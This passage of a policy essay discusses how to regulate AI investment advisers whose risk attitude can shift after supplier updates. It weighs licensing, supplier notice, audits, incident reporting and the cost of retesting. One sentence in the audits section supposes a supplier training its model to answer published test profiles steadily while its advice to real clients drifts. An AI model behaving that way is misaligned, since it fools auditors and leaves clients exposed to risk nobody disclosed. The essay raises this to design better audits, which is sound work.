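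Training is also an unreliable way to make a model meet a duty. If a supplier's update can change a model's risk attitude, it can change the model's loyalty too, so the firm would have to test for both. Herbster and colleagues found that training on risky financial data lowered a model's honesty score by about 10 points, so one fault in the training data could weaken several safeguards at once.

Imposing the duty on the AI itself would achieve little at present. Mills notes that AI systems have no legal personality in the UK, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. An AI adviser also has no money to compensate the client. The duty needs to stay with a firm that can pay compensation and can have its licence revoked.

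Like the SEC's 2023 proposal, some work on fiduciary duty overlooks shifts in an adviser's risk attitude. Megan Ji's *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (2017) argued that robo-advisers can meet the duty of care and that regulators should concentrate on conflicts of interest built into the algorithm. That was reasonable for software with fixed rules, whose risk attitude stayed the same until a programmer edited it. An AI adviser's risk attitude can shift without such an edit, so the duty of care deserves at least as much attention as conflicts of interest.

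### Licensing or examining the model

Human advisers usually have to pass an exam before they can advise the public, and a regulator could require the same of a model. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep some of the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with drugs.

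A conventional exam would not help with the example client because it tests knowledge. Two versions of an AI adviser could give identical answers about bonds, taxes and diversification while one recommended 52% in stocks and the other 65%. To detect that difference, examiners would have to include client profiles and repeat them many times. Even then, they would have to decide which allocations were acceptable, and both 52% and 65% might be.

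A licence would also have to specify a version, because a supplier could replace a model licensed only by name without applying again. But if the licence covered one fixed version, every update would need a new licence, and firms might keep using a worse model while they waited. A licence for the supplier's model alone would also not cover changes that the advisory firm made to its own instructions for the model.

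*Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry* (2018), by Tom Baker and Benedict Dellaert, argues on practical grounds that regulators should develop the expertise to assess automated advisers, including their algorithms and data. An automated adviser can serve many clients at little extra cost, so an examiner who assesses it once learns something about the advice they all receive, in far less time than it would take to examine 1,000 human advisers.

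Mills wants the FCA's laboratory to assess models used in finance and publish what it learns, without certifying them. One advantage over a licence is that firms could not cite an official certificate as proof that the current version was safe. But an assessment would not reveal a shift in a model's risk attitude unless the laboratory repeated it after each major update.

### Notice from suppliers

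Lawmakers could require suppliers to warn financial firms before changing or withdrawing a model, and to keep the old version available for a fixed period. The warning would make it easier for firms to test updates. These requirements would help small advisory firms most, because they have little power to negotiate such terms themselves.

The EU already has a similar rule for technology suppliers in general. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm's contract for a critical service must require the supplier to report any development that could materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. This would cover events such as an outage or a financial crisis at the supplier, but it might not cover a change in an AI model's risk attitude. A model that started recommending more stocks but answered as quickly and reliably as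 before would still meet most service levels.

In the UK, the Treasury can place the most important suppliers under regulators' direct oversight, but only to protect the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking the government for broader powers, which could perhaps let it require notice of changes that affect consumers but don't threaten the financial system.

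Notice alone would not be enough to detect the shift, because the firm would still have to test the update. The duty to notify would be more useful if it covered any change that could alter a model's answers, whatever the supplier's reason. Suppliers could fairly object that they sometimes have to fix a dangerous security flaw within hours. A sensible rule would let them make such a fix first and notify firms the same day.

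### Outside audits with published tests

An outside auditor could give an AI adviser the same client profiles at regular intervals and publish the results. If the May audit showed an average of 52% for moderate clients and the next one showed 65%, journalists, competitors and some clients would see the change even if the firm had not disclosed it.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws on experience in other industries to examine what makes AI audits effective. It stresses auditors' independence and their access to the systems they examine.

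An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors were more truthful when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central pool and checked some of their work. The factories then cut their pollution. An AI adviser's auditor would also be tempted to misreport if the firm could replace the auditor after an unfavourable finding.

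Who has to be audited also matters. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable discretion over whether it covers their tools. An audit rule for AI advisers should therefore apply to any automated system that recommends investments, however much the firm thinks its staff influence the result.

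The main weakness of periodic audits is that they may detect a shift long after it happens. If audits are annual and a shift is equally likely on any day, clients receive the new advice for an average of six months before the next audit. If the auditor publishes the exact test profiles, a supplier could also train its model to give steady answers to them while its advice to real clients drifts. An auditor can reduce this risk by publishing its methods and results but keeping some of the profiles secret and replacing them each year.

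### Incident reporting

Rusu wants major-incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes. Mills suggests a plan for handling AI incidents that affect several firms or authorities, with agreed roles and practice exercises.

The example client's new portfolio would probably never appear in an incident report, because the system did not fail, no money went missing and the recommendation was within the firm's policy band. The firm would have nothing to report unless it had measured the shift, and even then it might decide the shift was too small to report.

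Reports of near misses could still protect the client. Suppose ten firms use the same supplier, and one tests the June version and rejects it because it raises the stock allocation for moderate clients by 13 percentage points. Nobody has been harmed, but if that firm reports the result, the regulator can warn the other nine. The definition of a near miss would have to include versions that fail a firm's tests before release. The regulator should also not penalise firms for such reports, because penalties would give them a reason to test less.

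### Work by IOSCO and the Financial Stability Board

Two international bodies could eventually spread some of these ideas. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* in March 2025. It discusses automated advice as one use of AI and reliance on outside suppliers as one risk. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, examined how authorities could monitor AI adoption and firms' dependence on a few suppliers.

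IOSCO has since published a toolkit for supervisors, and in June 2026 the FSB consulted on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Mills observes that these bodies are not yet trying to set comprehensive standards. They are concerned about shared suppliers, which is relevant to an update that moves many firms' clients at once, but they treat this mainly as a threat to markets. The extra $650 million in stocks in the earlier example is a large added risk for 100,000 clients, even though it is a tiny share of the world's stock markets.

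### Technology-neutral rules or rules for AI

Most of these proposals depend on whether AI needs rules of its own. Defenders of technology-neutral rules argue that the law should give a client the same protection whether a person, a spreadsheet or a language model added the extra 13 points of stocks, because the client loses the same $1,950 in a 30% market fall. Neutral rules also apply to a new technology as soon as it appears, without new legislation.

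They avoid awkward definitions too. Once a rule depends on the type of technology, firms have a reason to choose whichever type has fewer obligations, as US banks do now that SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. (The bank agencies have promised to request information on such systems.)

The best argument for AI-specific rules is that many supposedly neutral rules are designed for people and conventional software, where someone at the firm decides to change the advice and knows about it. For example, Form ADV usually requires details of a new human adviser but not of a new model. Annual reviews made sense when a method stayed the same for years, but an update to a language model can change every client's advice overnight.

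General principles are also hard to apply without detail. Retail Banker International published a complaint that firms find it harder to demonstrate outcomes under the Consumer Duty as AI makes more decisions, and that the FCA needs to help them meet the standard it has set. A firm that has to guess what "good outcomes" means for an AI adviser may choose whatever is easiest to measure.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because a rule can address the problem without mentioning AI. It could require any firm that automates its recommendations to test them whenever the system changes, record which version produced each one, and explain any large change in the average advice to similar clients. This would cover a spreadsheet, a robo-adviser with fixed rules and a language model. ESMA's guidelines on testing algorithms already cover part of this. The rule would catch the move from 52%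 to 65%, provided it also covered changes made by suppliers and specified how large a change a firm must explain.

### What retesting would cost

Opponents of such a rule could reasonably object to the cost of testing after every update. A full comparison of the new version with the old one needs about 3,100 replies from the model, which would cost $155 at an assumed five cents each. If the staff who run the test, investigate the results and approve the release cost another $6,000 each time, and the firm retests six times a year (twice for the supplier's updates and four times for changes to its own instructions), the total would be about $37,000 a year.

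| | Firm with 100,000 clients | Firm with 300 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of retesting | $36,930 | $36,930 |
| Cost per client | $0.37 | $123 |
| Yearly fee per client, at 0.25% of $50,000 | $125 | $125 |

Testing would take up a very small share of the large firm's fees but nearly all of the small firm's. A strict testing requirement could therefore push small firms out of the market or back to fixed rules, leaving more clients dependent on a few large advisers. A trade body or regulator could reduce the burden by supplying shared tests, including the client profiles and the software to run them, though each firm would still have to test its own version of the AI adviser.

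A regulator could also let firms run a short test first. Twenty replies for each of 20 profiles would cost $20 at the same price and detect a general shift of about 3 points. The firm would run the full comparison when the short test found a shift, and otherwise once or twice a year to look for changes that affect only some clients. The small firm's costs would fall by more than half if the short test were mostly automatic, and the firm would still catch a 13-point shift before clients received the new advice.

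Testing also takes time. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending an agent until it passes again, which could leave clients without advice. Keeping the old version in use can also do harm. If the update repairs a serious fault, such as a failure to keep enough cash for a known mortgage payment, some clients will continue to get bad advice during testing.

To reduce such delays for medical devices that use AI, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A financial regulator could approve a similar plan for an advisory firm. The plan might let the firm release any update that keeps the average recommendation for every client profile within 5 points of the last approved version.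 The June update would fail that test by 8 points, and someone at the firm would have to explain why before the client saw it.
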